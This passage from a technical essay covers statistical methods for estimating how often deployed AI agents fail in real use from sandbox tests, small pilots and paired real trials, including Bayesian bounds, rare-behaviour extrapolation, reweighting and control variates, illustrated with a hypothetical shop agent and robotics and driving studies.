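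Ruhlmann and colleagues avoid this assumption with flow matching, a technique that trains a neural network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. Their method learns two such movements. The first turns a real observation y into one that the simulator could have produced. The second corrects the resulting posterior. For a calibration pair (θ₁, y), the method draws θ₀ from the simulation-based posterior and defines intermediate points θₜ = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁. It then trains a network u to minimise the average of

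‖u(t, θₜ, y) − (θ₁ − θ₀)‖²,

so that u learns the direction and distance from the simulator's answer to the true one. Because u also receives the real observation, it can use information that the first step lost.

In one experiment, Ruhlmann and colleagues increased the direct effect of θ on y and compared the full method with the first step alone, using 1,000 pairs. They measured error by how accurately a classifier could tell the method's output from correct answers, where 50% is ideal. With no direct effect, the accuracy was 58% for the full method and 61% for the first step. At an intermediate strength it was 69% and 78%, and at the highest strength 55% and 71%. The second step helped most when the direct effect was strongest and the assumption failed badly, but it did not remove the error.

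Across four tasks with 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 pairs, every method that used pairs generally improved with more pairs. The flow-matching method was usually the most accurate, especially with few pairs. RoPE's intervals were better calibrated on one task with small calibration sets, apparently because it stays close to the prior. On the wind tunnel task, no method was well calibrated even with 1,000 pairs.

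Ruhlmann and colleagues also tested a wrong prior on the wind tunnel. The real hatch angles ranged from 0 to 45 degrees, but the simulations covered only 10 to 20. RoPE did not improve as they added pairs, because it averages posteriors from the simulations and so has almost no way to infer an angle that they never included. Wehenkel and colleagues had found RoPE fairly robust to a wrong prior, but in milder cases.

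### Text in place of pairs

*MA-SBI* challenges the need for calibration pairs. In this paper, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts often have written descriptions of the conditions behind their data, such as public-health bulletins or the instructions for an experiment. Their method converts a description z into numbers, predicts the simulator's error δ(z) from them, and evaluates the ordinary posterior at the corrected observation:

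q(θ | y − δ(z)).

For the shop, z might be a note that the pilot ran during a sale, when customers with routine requests also have long conversations.

The text can identify which error applies, but the method still has to estimate the size of that error. In the main version, each training example consists of a description, a real observation and a simulation run with the inputs that produced that observation. The method estimates δ from the difference between the real and simulated observations. Arunkumar and colleagues stress that this requires no record of θ. In their synthetic benchmarks, the matching is automatic because they create the "real" observation by adding a shift to a simulated one. In practice, an analyst would often have to know θ already to run the simulator with the right inputs. The shop, for example, would need to know the real share of unusual requests before it could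 run the matching sandbox.

Their theory also shows that, in a simple normal model, text can reduce the squared error by at most a constant times the mutual information between the text and the simulator's error. Mutual information measures how much the text reveals about the error, so a description that contains no information about the error cannot improve the estimate.

On a benchmark with four kinds of shift, each described by a sentence, the method performed as well as an ideal estimator unaffected by the mismatch. On a model of human decision-making, it closed the whole gap between ordinary estimation and the ideal, while RoPE with calibration pairs closed 80% of it. The comparison on the first benchmark used Arunkumar and colleagues' own reimplementation of RoPE. These tests are unusually well suited to text descriptions because a few sentences identify the shift exactly. When the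 mismatch was a weekend reporting delay, RoPE did much better.

For real COVID data, Arunkumar and colleagues used another version that estimates errors from the differences between the observations and the fitted simulator. It improved the average negative log-likelihood of the data from 6.93 to 3.16 (lower is better). The true parameters are unknown, so this score measures only how well the method predicts the observations. This version would not solve the shop's problem either, because a sandbox that fits perfectly leaves no differences from which to learn a correction, whatever the text describes.

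### What a calibration pair would be for a deployed AI system

Calibration pairs for the mix of requests are fairly easy to collect, because staff can read conversations and label them. For the failure rate, the natural source of a pair is an earlier system with both sandbox results and a known failure rate in deployment. A million real conversations with one agent would give a very precise estimate of its failure rate but still only one pair.

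One pair of sandbox and real-world failure rates is not enough to determine whether a correction should multiply the sandbox rate or add to it. In an earlier example, the shop's current agent failed 2 times per 1,000 in the sandbox and 8 times per 1,000 with real customers, and its successor failed 1.5 times per 1,000 in the sandbox. The current agent's rates fit two assumptions exactly: that the real rate is always four times the sandbox rate, or that the sandbox always misses 6 failures per 1,000. The first assumption gives a forecast of 6 failures per 1,000 for the successor, and the second gives 7.5.

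The existing methods would also need some adaptation, because RoPE runs the simulator at the known value of θ, but a failure rate is an output of the sandbox, not a setting. Many combinations of customers and tool errors could produce 8 failures per 1,000, and they would imply different corrections for the next agent.

*Mind the Gap* (Algren, Golling and colleagues, 2025), a particle-physics paper, compares calibration to testing a scale with known weights. The correction then works for any object, whether a penguin or a banana, because the reading depends only on mass. Similarly, a correction from an earlier agent carries over to a new one only if the sandbox's error depends on properties the two agents share. Wehenkel and colleagues make a similar assumption, that calibration pairs and new cases come from the same distribution. They warn that if the two do not overlap at all, even a very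 large calibration set may not help.

Few suitable pairs are public. Hickok's robot benchmark has five, one for each control system. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues provides none, because its human customers were paid participants. OpenAI could measure rates in production for its replay study because it has access to ChatGPT traffic, which most outside evaluators lack. Senouf and Ruhlmann and their colleagues tested calibration sets as small as 10 pairs, but they used at least 1,000 further labelled cases to check the results. A developer that released a new agent every two months would need 20 months to collect 10 pairs, and would have none left for checking. Running the same cases in the sandbox and the real world can provide more comparisons for a single system, but only for cases that are safe to run.

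For the most severe failures, even the available pairs of sandbox and real-world failure rates may contain little information. Suppose an earlier system caused a certain failure in 1 of 1,000 sandbox runs and never in a million real uses. Its real rate was probably below 3 in a million, so the sandbox probably overstated it by a factor of at least 300. But the data are consistent with a factor of either 400 or 400,000.

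## How many real-world failures an adjustment needs

That range is so wide because the earlier system never failed in real use. A correction's precision depends on how many failures the developer has counted, so extra uses help only by producing more failures.

Failure rates can differ by factors of ten or a thousand, so it is convenient to write the correction as the logarithm of a ratio:

γ = ln(real rate / sandbox rate).

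Adding γ to the logarithm of the sandbox rate multiplies that rate by e^γ. If the shop's agent fails once per 1,000 runs in the sandbox and 5 times per 1,000 with real customers, γ is ln 5, or about 1.6. If the sandbox is accurate, γ is 0.

### The standard error of the correction

Suppose the developer counts k_real failures in n_real real uses and k_sim failures in n_sim sandbox runs. The estimate of γ is

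ln(k_real / n_real) − ln(k_sim / n_sim).

Its standard error follows in four steps:

1. The number of rare, independent failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count of k therefore has a standard deviation of about √k.
2. Relative to the count itself, this is √k / k = 1/√k.
3. A small relative change in a number is about equal to the change in its logarithm, so ln k has a standard deviation of about 1/√k and a variance of 1/k.
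4. The developer knows n_real and n_sim exactly, and the two tests are independent, so the variances add up:

SE(γ) ≈ √(1/k_real + 1/k_sim).

The 95% interval for γ is its estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (SE). The interval for the multiplier e^γ runs from its estimate divided by exp(1.96 · SE) to its estimate multiplied by exp(1.96 · SE).

Developers can do many sandbox runs, so suppose that k_sim is large enough for its contribution to the uncertainty to be ignored. To know the multiplier to within a factor of two, the developer needs 1.96/√k_real to be at most ln 2, or 0.693. So k_real must be at least (1.96/0.693)², or 8 real-world failures.

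| Real failures | Multiplier known to within a factor of | Turns needed at 10 per 100,000 | Turns needed at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 4 | 2.7 | 40,000 | 40 million |
| 8 | 2.0 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| 16 | 1.6 | 160,000 | 160 million |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1 million | 1 billion |

If the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day, each 20 turns long, it will collect 80,000 turns in four days and 80 million in eleven years.

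These numbers are slightly optimistic. An exact calculation for eight failures gives a range of 0.43 to 1.97 times the estimate, which extends further down than the range the formula gives. The number of failures also varies by chance. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, only 55% of samples of 80,000 turns contain eight or more failures, and a developer who wants a 90% chance of seeing at least eight should plan for about 120,000 turns. Someone also has to confirm the failures, since an automated grader with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 80 false alarms in 80,000 turns. The failures also have to be independent, because five wrong refunds caused by one confusing product page count as little more than one failure.

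The precision of the multiplier also depends on the number of sandbox failures. The shop has seen one failure in 1,000 sandbox runs, so even with unlimited real data it would know the multiplier only to within a factor of seven. With 80 sandbox failures and eight real ones, it would know the multiplier to within a factor of 2.1. Running the same cases in the sandbox and in the real world can reduce the error further.

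Once the shop has recorded eight real failures, however, it no longer needs the sandbox to estimate the current agent's failure rate. It can divide eight by the number of real uses and get an estimate accurate to within the same factor of two. The correction is useful only for forecasting the failure rate of another agent, or of the same agent under new conditions, and only if γ stays the same.

Even very large companies have few failures to count in some categories. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations and graded one turn in each. They found extremist content at a rate of 0.8 per 100,000, or about two cases. For GPT-5.4, they sampled about 700,000 conversations and found 4.6 per 100,000, or about 32 cases. The measured rate rose by a factor of 5.6, but according to the formula, the true factor could be between 1.3 and 23. Discovering a new kind of failure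 takes even more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A type would be nearly certain to appear that often if its rate were 2.9 per 100,000, which would produce about 20 cases on average.

### When the pilot shows no failures

If there are no real failures, the estimate of γ is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to every count, so 500 runs without a failure give a rate of 1 per 1,000. The estimate can then be calculated, but the added half-failure determines its value.

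Runs without a failure still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley presented to doctors in 1983 in "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats his warning for surgeons, who might consider a technique safe because none of their patients has had a complication yet. After 500 real runs without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 6 per 1,000, which is six times the sandbox rate. These runs don't give a lower limit above zero.

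A Bayesian analysis can give a lower bound by using the sandbox. Suppose the shop treats the sandbox rate of 1 per 1,000 as exact and gives γ a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This means that it is 95% sure the real rate is within a factor of seven of the sandbox rate. If the sandbox is right, 500 real runs should produce 0.5 failures on average. For any other γ, the average is 0.5e^γ, so the probability of seeing none is exp(−0.5e^γ). The posterior is therefore

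p(γ | no failures) ∝ exp(−γ²/2) · exp(−0.5e^γ).

Numerical integration shows that 95% of this distribution lies below γ = 0.89, which corresponds to a rate of 2.4 per 1,000. The bound has fallen from 6 to 2.4 per 1,000 without any extra runs. To reach the same bound with the rule of three, the shop would have needed about 1,250 clean runs instead of 500.

The improvement comes from the prior. Before the shop has done any real runs, the prior alone gives a 95% bound of 5.2 per 1,000, which is lower than the rule of three gives after 500 clean runs. The bound also depends on where the prior is centred. If the shop expects real customers to cause 2.7 times as many failures as simulated ones (γ = 1), the same 500 clean runs give a bound of 4.0 per 1,000.

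Widening the prior does not reliably make the bound more cautious. With a standard deviation of 2, the bound is 27 per 1,000 before any real runs, but again about 2.4 after 500 clean runs. A wide prior on a logarithmic scale makes both very low and very high rates more plausible, and clean runs rule out only the high ones.

Suppose the agent fails five times as often in real use as in the sandbox, or in 5 of 1,000 uses. The shop would still see no failures in 500 runs 8% of the time (0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 0.08). It would then report a bound of 2.4 per 1,000, less than half the true rate, whereas the rule of three's bound of 6 would be correct. Seeing one failure would raise the Bayesian bound only to 4.0, which is still too low. At this failure rate, the shop would see either no failures or one about 29% of the time, so its 95% bound would be wrong in 29% of pilots. The prior gives only a 5% chance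 that the real failure rate is at least five times the sandbox rate. If the prior accurately describes how sandboxes err, the bound will be right 95% of the time on average, but the 500 runs can hardly test whether it does.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, nevertheless recommend informative priors for these cases. They note that priors meant to be neutral can produce different bounds. For 500 clean runs, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a bound of 6.0 per 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, which is also standard, gives 3.8. They also warn that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to worse decisions later. If the shop used 6 per 1,000 as the new agent's expected failure rate, it would prefer an old agent known to fail 5 times per 1,000, even though an agent with that known rate would rarely get through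 500 runs without a failure.

Their argument is strongest when the prior rests on experience, such as a record of how far earlier sandbox rates were from real ones. Without a record, a standard deviation of 1 is a guess, and a very bad one for some tests. On OpenAI's stress-testing suite, the harassment rate was about 330 times the production rate, and the natural log of that ratio is almost six standard deviations from zero.

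The prior matters little after a few real failures. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 carries about as much information as one observed failure, because the variance of ln k is 1/k, where k is the number of failures. After eight real failures, the prior reduces the margin only from a factor of 2.0 to 1.9.

### Extrapolating from the highest-risk queries

For failures much rarer than 1 in 100,000, even the sandbox may produce too few cases to estimate the rate by counting them. Several methods can estimate such rates from far fewer runs. They can make the sandbox's contribution to the standard error, 1/k_sim, very small, but they don't supply real failures, so they don't change 1/k_real.

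Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the yes-or-no outcome of each test with a probability. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will contain the failure. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a short test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's own output probabilities.
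2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries with at least that score.
4. Extend the line to larger n to predict the riskiest query in a larger deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The highest values from many different distributions behave in one of a few standard ways, and the line corresponds to one of these. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000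 a probability of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes in this test, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

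A failure rate depends on the average elicitation probability over all queries, not the highest one. Aggregate risk, as Jones and colleagues call the chance that at least one of n queries produces the failure, is a closer match. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller test sampled real answers and searched them for key terms. Its average error for the riskiest query was only a factor of 1.5, but it extrapolated to at most 10,000 queries.

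The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. This works if the pattern continues, but many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes a similar problem, in which forecasts tend to be too high in typical cases, which is the safer direction, but can be too low if the test queries miss a rare type of query that often causes failures.

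The shop's double refunds, which follow timeouts in the real payment system, are an example. If no test query involves a timeout, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary difficult requests, and the line fitted to them will contain no information about timeouts.

### Oversampling risky cases and reweighting

Another approach is to make failures common on purpose, count them, and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the answers that a model gives to a fixed query. They create an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, and draw m answers x₁, …, x_m from that version. If p(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, q(x) is the same probability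 for the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. In 500 attempts, the original would probably produce none and the unsafe version about 50. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

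The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice, it also has to produce them reasonably often. On 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Short tests miss many failures. With ordinary sampling, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts at each.

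Related methods have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start from a model whose safety training has made a failure rare, reverse the effect of that training until the failure is common, then extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was more accurate when the failure took a single form, but it was sometimes far off when there were several forms, because the altered model did not always reproduce them all. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a 2026 forum post about a similar method, gives an example. If the altered model insults people only by calling them "numbskull", the forecast will miss the cases in which the original model would have said "buffoon".

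All these estimates apply only to the queries in the test, and small differences in wording can change the failure rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for the original wording would therefore be of little use if customers phrase the question differently. Angell and colleagues predicted the risk of unseen queries accurately, but they split one collection of rewordings at random, so the test and "deployment" queries came from the same distribution. They leave a realistic distribution of ordinary user prompts to future work.

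Developers can also oversample the queries themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school mathematics problems whose names and numbers they could vary. Failures were highly concentrated. In one type of problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning which values caused failures and testing those more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Each failure is then weighted by P(z)/Q(z), where P(z) is how often problem z occurs in the target population and Q(z) is how often the test used it. Kim and colleagues knew P because they had defined it, with every problem equally likely, but a developer has to estimate P for real customers.

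An estimate based on an artificial P can be precise, but it doesn't measure the real-world failure rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, which lets them estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. They explicitly present their results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

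For the shop, estimating P may be fairly easy. If it tests only unusual requests, on 1% of which its agent fails, 1,000 runs will produce about ten failures instead of one. It then multiplies the 1% by the share of unusual requests among real customers. If that share is wrong, extra testing won't correct the resulting error. But unusual requests are common enough that the shop can measure their share fairly well from its pilot of 200 conversations, even though the pilot is far too small to measure the failure rate directly.

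This corrects the mix of requests, but the agent may still fail more often on real unusual requests than on simulated ones. Checking that requires real failures, which oversampling can also help find. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, and they suggest skewing the sample towards risky conversations and correcting for the skew afterwards. Suppose a developer knows that all such failures occur in a recognisable 1% of traffic. It still needs about 80 million real conversations to get eight failures, but it has to grade only 800,000 of them. If some failures occur in the other 99%, it will miss them and underestimate the rate.

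## Correcting simulated results with paired real trials

A developer can get more out of a few real trials by repeating each one in the sandbox. The difference between the paired outcomes is the sandbox's error on that case, and averaging these errors over a random sample of cases gives an estimate of the sandbox's overall error. If the real and simulated trials used different cases, their failure counts could differ just because one set was harder. Pairing removes that source of noise.

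### Adding back the average difference

Suppose the shop now counts any request that its agent doesn't resolve correctly as a failure. These failures are much more common than wrong refunds. The agent handles 200 randomly chosen real requests. The shop rebuilds each one in the sandbox, with the same order and opening message, and runs the agent on it again. It also builds 10,000 more sandbox cases from other real requests that staff had handled.

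Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine the two sets of results. Let y be 1 if the agent fails on a real case and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the same score for case x in the sandbox. With n paired trials and N cases run only in the sandbox, the estimated failure rate is

r̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first term is the average simulated outcome, and the second is the average real-minus-simulated difference in the pairs. For example, an agent might fail on 20% of the 10,000 sandbox cases. If it fails on 30% of the 200 paired cases in reality and 22% in the sandbox, the estimate is 20% + (30% − 22%) = 28%.

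The 200 real trials alone would have given a failure rate of 30%. Those requests seem slightly harder than usual, since the agent failed on 22% of them in the sandbox but only 20% of the larger set. The corrected estimate allows for this. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, called the difference estimator, to combine a small survey with easily collected information about a whole population.

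The average difference is an adjustment term:

γ = real failure rate − sandbox failure rate.

Here γ is a difference rather than the logarithm of a ratio, but it plays the same role. In the earlier equation S = θ + γ, only the prior could separate θ from γ. The shop can now measure the sandbox rate from the sandbox runs and γ from the pairs, so it needs no prior for either.

### Why a poor sandbox causes no bias

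If all the cases come from the same population, the expected value of the estimate is

E[r̂] = E[f] + E[y] − E[f] = E[y],

which is the real failure rate. The sandbox's contribution cancels out, however inaccurate it is. If the agent failed in every sandbox run, for example, the first term would be 100%, the average difference would be 30% − 100% = −70%, and the estimate would be 30%, the same as from the real trials alone.

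Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, give the same proof for any predictor of real outcomes, provided that it wasn't trained on the outcomes of the trials used to correct it. If the shop adjusted its sandbox until it reproduced the 200 paired outcomes, the differences would be misleadingly small and the guarantee would fail.

A poor sandbox can still make the estimate less precise. The 95% interval is approximately

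r̂ ± 1.96 · √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N).

More sandbox runs shrink only the second part. Suppose that, of the 200 paired cases, 36 failed in both places, 24 only in reality and 8 only in the sandbox. The interval is then plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 from the real trials alone. If each sandbox outcome were instead a coin toss, the interval would widen to plus or minus 9.5 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the shop would do better to ignore the sandbox.

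### Control variates and correlation

The method of control variates avoids this loss by giving the sandbox a weight, β. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use the estimate

r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − βf(xᵢ)) + (1/N) Σⱼ βf(xⱼ).

At β = 1 this is the previous formula, and at β = 0 it ignores the sandbox. For a fixed β, the variance is

(1/n)[Var(y) − 2β·Cov(f, y) + β²·Var(f)] + (1/N)·β²·Var(f).

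This is a quadratic in β with its minimum at

β = [N/(N + n)] · Cov(f, y)/Var(f).

Putting this value back into the formula gives a variance of

(1/n) · Var(y) · [1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on the same cases. If ρ is 0, the best β is also 0 and the sandbox neither helps nor harms.

In the shop's 200 pairs, the correlation ρ is 0.60 and the best β is 0.65. The estimate becomes 28.7%, plus or minus 5.1 points, which is as precise as an estimate from about 310 real trials without a sandbox. With unlimited sandbox runs, each paired trial gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) real trials without a sandbox. That number is 1.1 when ρ is 0.3, 1.6 at 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

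This correlation, ρ, is between simulated and real outcomes on individual cases for a single system, and it may be low even when a simulator ranks systems perfectly. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of requests and another on 30%, in both the sandbox and the real world, but each agent's sandbox failures are unrelated to its real failures on the same requests. The sandbox gives the right rates and the right ranking, but its results on individual requests don't help to correct the estimate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real robot performance, but each data point is a control program's average over 20 starting arrangements, so the correlations don't show how many real trials a paired correction would save. Li and colleagues list the link between simulation and reality among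 the quantities that current reports rarely state, so a developer will usually have to measure ρ from its own paired trials.

### Savings on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference, on a Franka Panda robot arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The first control program had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects.

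Each object started from five positions on the real table. The robot scored 0 if it did not grasp the object, 1 if it placed the object correctly, and a value in between for partial success. The object's real score was the average of these five scores. A single simulated run from the same starting position is unlikely to predict the real result well, so Badithela and colleagues ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions around each real one and averaged the results. They also gave the real and simulated robots the same random seed, because this control program makes some random choices.

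The SureSim experiment used 60 paired objects and up to 700 more that existed only in simulation. The 90% confidence interval for the average real score was 0.187 wide with the 60 real results alone and 0.16 wide with SureSim, a reduction of 14%. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an equally narrow interval without the simulator.

They then used up to 2,100 additional simulated objects to test π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. This time each trial combined an object with one starting position.

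| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings in the first two tests are smaller than the variances suggest. For the tomato program, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, so one might expect savings of nearly half. The shortfall probably comes from how SureSim calculates its intervals. Its method guarantees the stated coverage for any number of trials, but has to allow for the largest differences the scoring scale permits.

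Running more simulations could not make up the shortfall. In the π₀ test with four positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulations. When Badithela and colleagues reused their simulated objects to produce up to 50,000 more results, the interval's width leveled off at a limit set by the 60 differences between real and simulated results.

The third test is the same as the second but leaves out the hardest starting position. Without that position, the robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures. The average simulated score, 0.932, was within about 5 percentage points of the real one. But the differences between paired simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so the correction added noise.

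### Larger savings on driving measurements

Luo, Yang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, found that this method reduced the need for real trials much more with driving software. They used a simulator to reconstruct scenes from recorded real drives, then ran the same software through them again. To estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections, they used 138 pairs of real and simulated scenes and 781 additional simulated scenes.

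The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Real trials alone would have required 807 scenes to match the precision of the 138 pairs. The number of simulations was now the main limit, since with 781 additional simulated scenes, even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 85%. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance of the same measurement fell by 70%.

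These results concern distances, which are much easier to predict than failures. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on traffic, and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scene reproduces most of that variation, even if it doesn't predict which scenes lead to a collision.

In a separate test, Luo and colleagues used simulations in which other road users did not react to the car to predict the results of simulations in which they did, which take more compute. The correlation was only about 0.43 for a yes-or-no measure of whether the car came within one second of a collision. At that correlation, a direct correction can reduce the number of runs needed with reactive road users by at most 18%.

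The method helped even less with a four-legged robot. The metric was how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity, and the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.07. With 200 pairs and 400 additional simulations, the variance fell by 0.3%.

They then trained a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, leaving 150 for the correction. The net reduction in variance was about 6%.

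### A dispute about the intervals

Badithela and colleagues argue that Sim2Val's confidence intervals can be too narrow. Sim2Val estimates the best β and the variance from a small number of pairs, then puts that estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality,

Pr(|r̂ − r| ≥ a) ≤ Var(r̂)/a².

The inequality holds for the actual variance, so if the variance is underestimated, the resulting interval has no guarantee. This risk is greatest when there are few pairs, which is also when a developer most needs the sandbox.

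To check this, Badithela and colleagues generated artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 additional simulated values. As the simulated data increased, Sim2Val's intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, in the same settings where they were narrower than SureSim's. SureSim's intervals met their stated coverage throughout.

The size of this failure is surprising because Chebyshev's inequality normally gives very wide intervals. With the correct variance, its 90% interval extends 3.2 standard errors in each direction, almost twice as far as a normal approximation. An interval that undercovers therefore implies a large error in the estimated average or its variance. Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating β from the same pairs introduces a very small bias, and suggest using separate data to remove it. They also allow other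 ways of constructing the interval. The criticism therefore applies to how they calculate intervals, not to the general advantage of control variates.

Another drawback of Chebyshev's inequality is that its intervals are very wide at the high confidence levels safety tests often require. At 99.99% confidence, the interval extends 100 standard errors in each direction, compared with 3.9 for a normal approximation. SureSim's intervals widen much more slowly as the required confidence rises. They require scores with known upper and lower limits, which yes-or-no failure scores always have.

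### The ceiling for rare failures

Correlations above 0.9 are impossible for many rare failures, even with a very informative sandbox. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of cases in the sandbox and on 1% in the real world. Write a for the sandbox rate and b for the real rate. The highest possible correlation follows in four steps:

1. The covariance is Pr(both fail) − ab.
2. Both can fail at most as often as the rarer failure occurs, so Pr(both fail) is at most b, and the covariance is at most b − ab = b(1 − a).
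3. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so the two variances are a(1 − a) and b(1 − b).
4. Dividing the squared covariance by the product of the variances gives

ρ² ≤ b(1 − a) / [a(1 − b)] = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.09.

Out of 1,000 cases, the agent fails 100 in the sandbox and about 10 of those in reality. Even if those 10 include every real failure, the paired correction reduces the number of randomly chosen real trials needed by at most 9%. The sandbox identifies the 100 risky cases but not which of them the agent will fail in reality, and most of the uncertainty is about how many it will fail.

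Using the full difference (β = 1) would raise the variance per trial to 0.082, from 0.0099 for the real outcomes alone, because about 90 of the 1,000 pairs would be false alarms. The best weight is β = 0.1, because a flagged case has a one in ten chance of being a real failure.

The ceiling depends on how different the two failure rates are:

| Sandbox failure rate | Real failure rate | Largest possible saving in random real trials |
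|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 20% |

The last row uses the rates from the earlier example of wrong refunds at the shop. At those rates, the sandbox misses at least four-fifths of the real failures, so it cannot predict them well either.

A sandbox that gives graded scores can sometimes save more real trials than the limit for yes-or-no results allows. Suppose the shop reran the flagged cases many times and found that half were harmless in reality, while the other half had a 20% chance of a real failure. The shop could use this distinction to save up to 19% of real trials instead of 9%.

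Simulated results may save few real trials, however, even when the sandbox and the real world have the same failure rate. Suppose the sandbox is a perfect copy of the world, and the agent fails at random on 1% of unusual requests, which make up 40% of the total. A request that fails in the sandbox will usually succeed in reality, because failures are rare and random. The correlation between one sandbox run and one real run of the same request is 0.006. Even repeating every sandbox case indefinitely, which would reveal its exact risk, would save only 0.6% of real trials.

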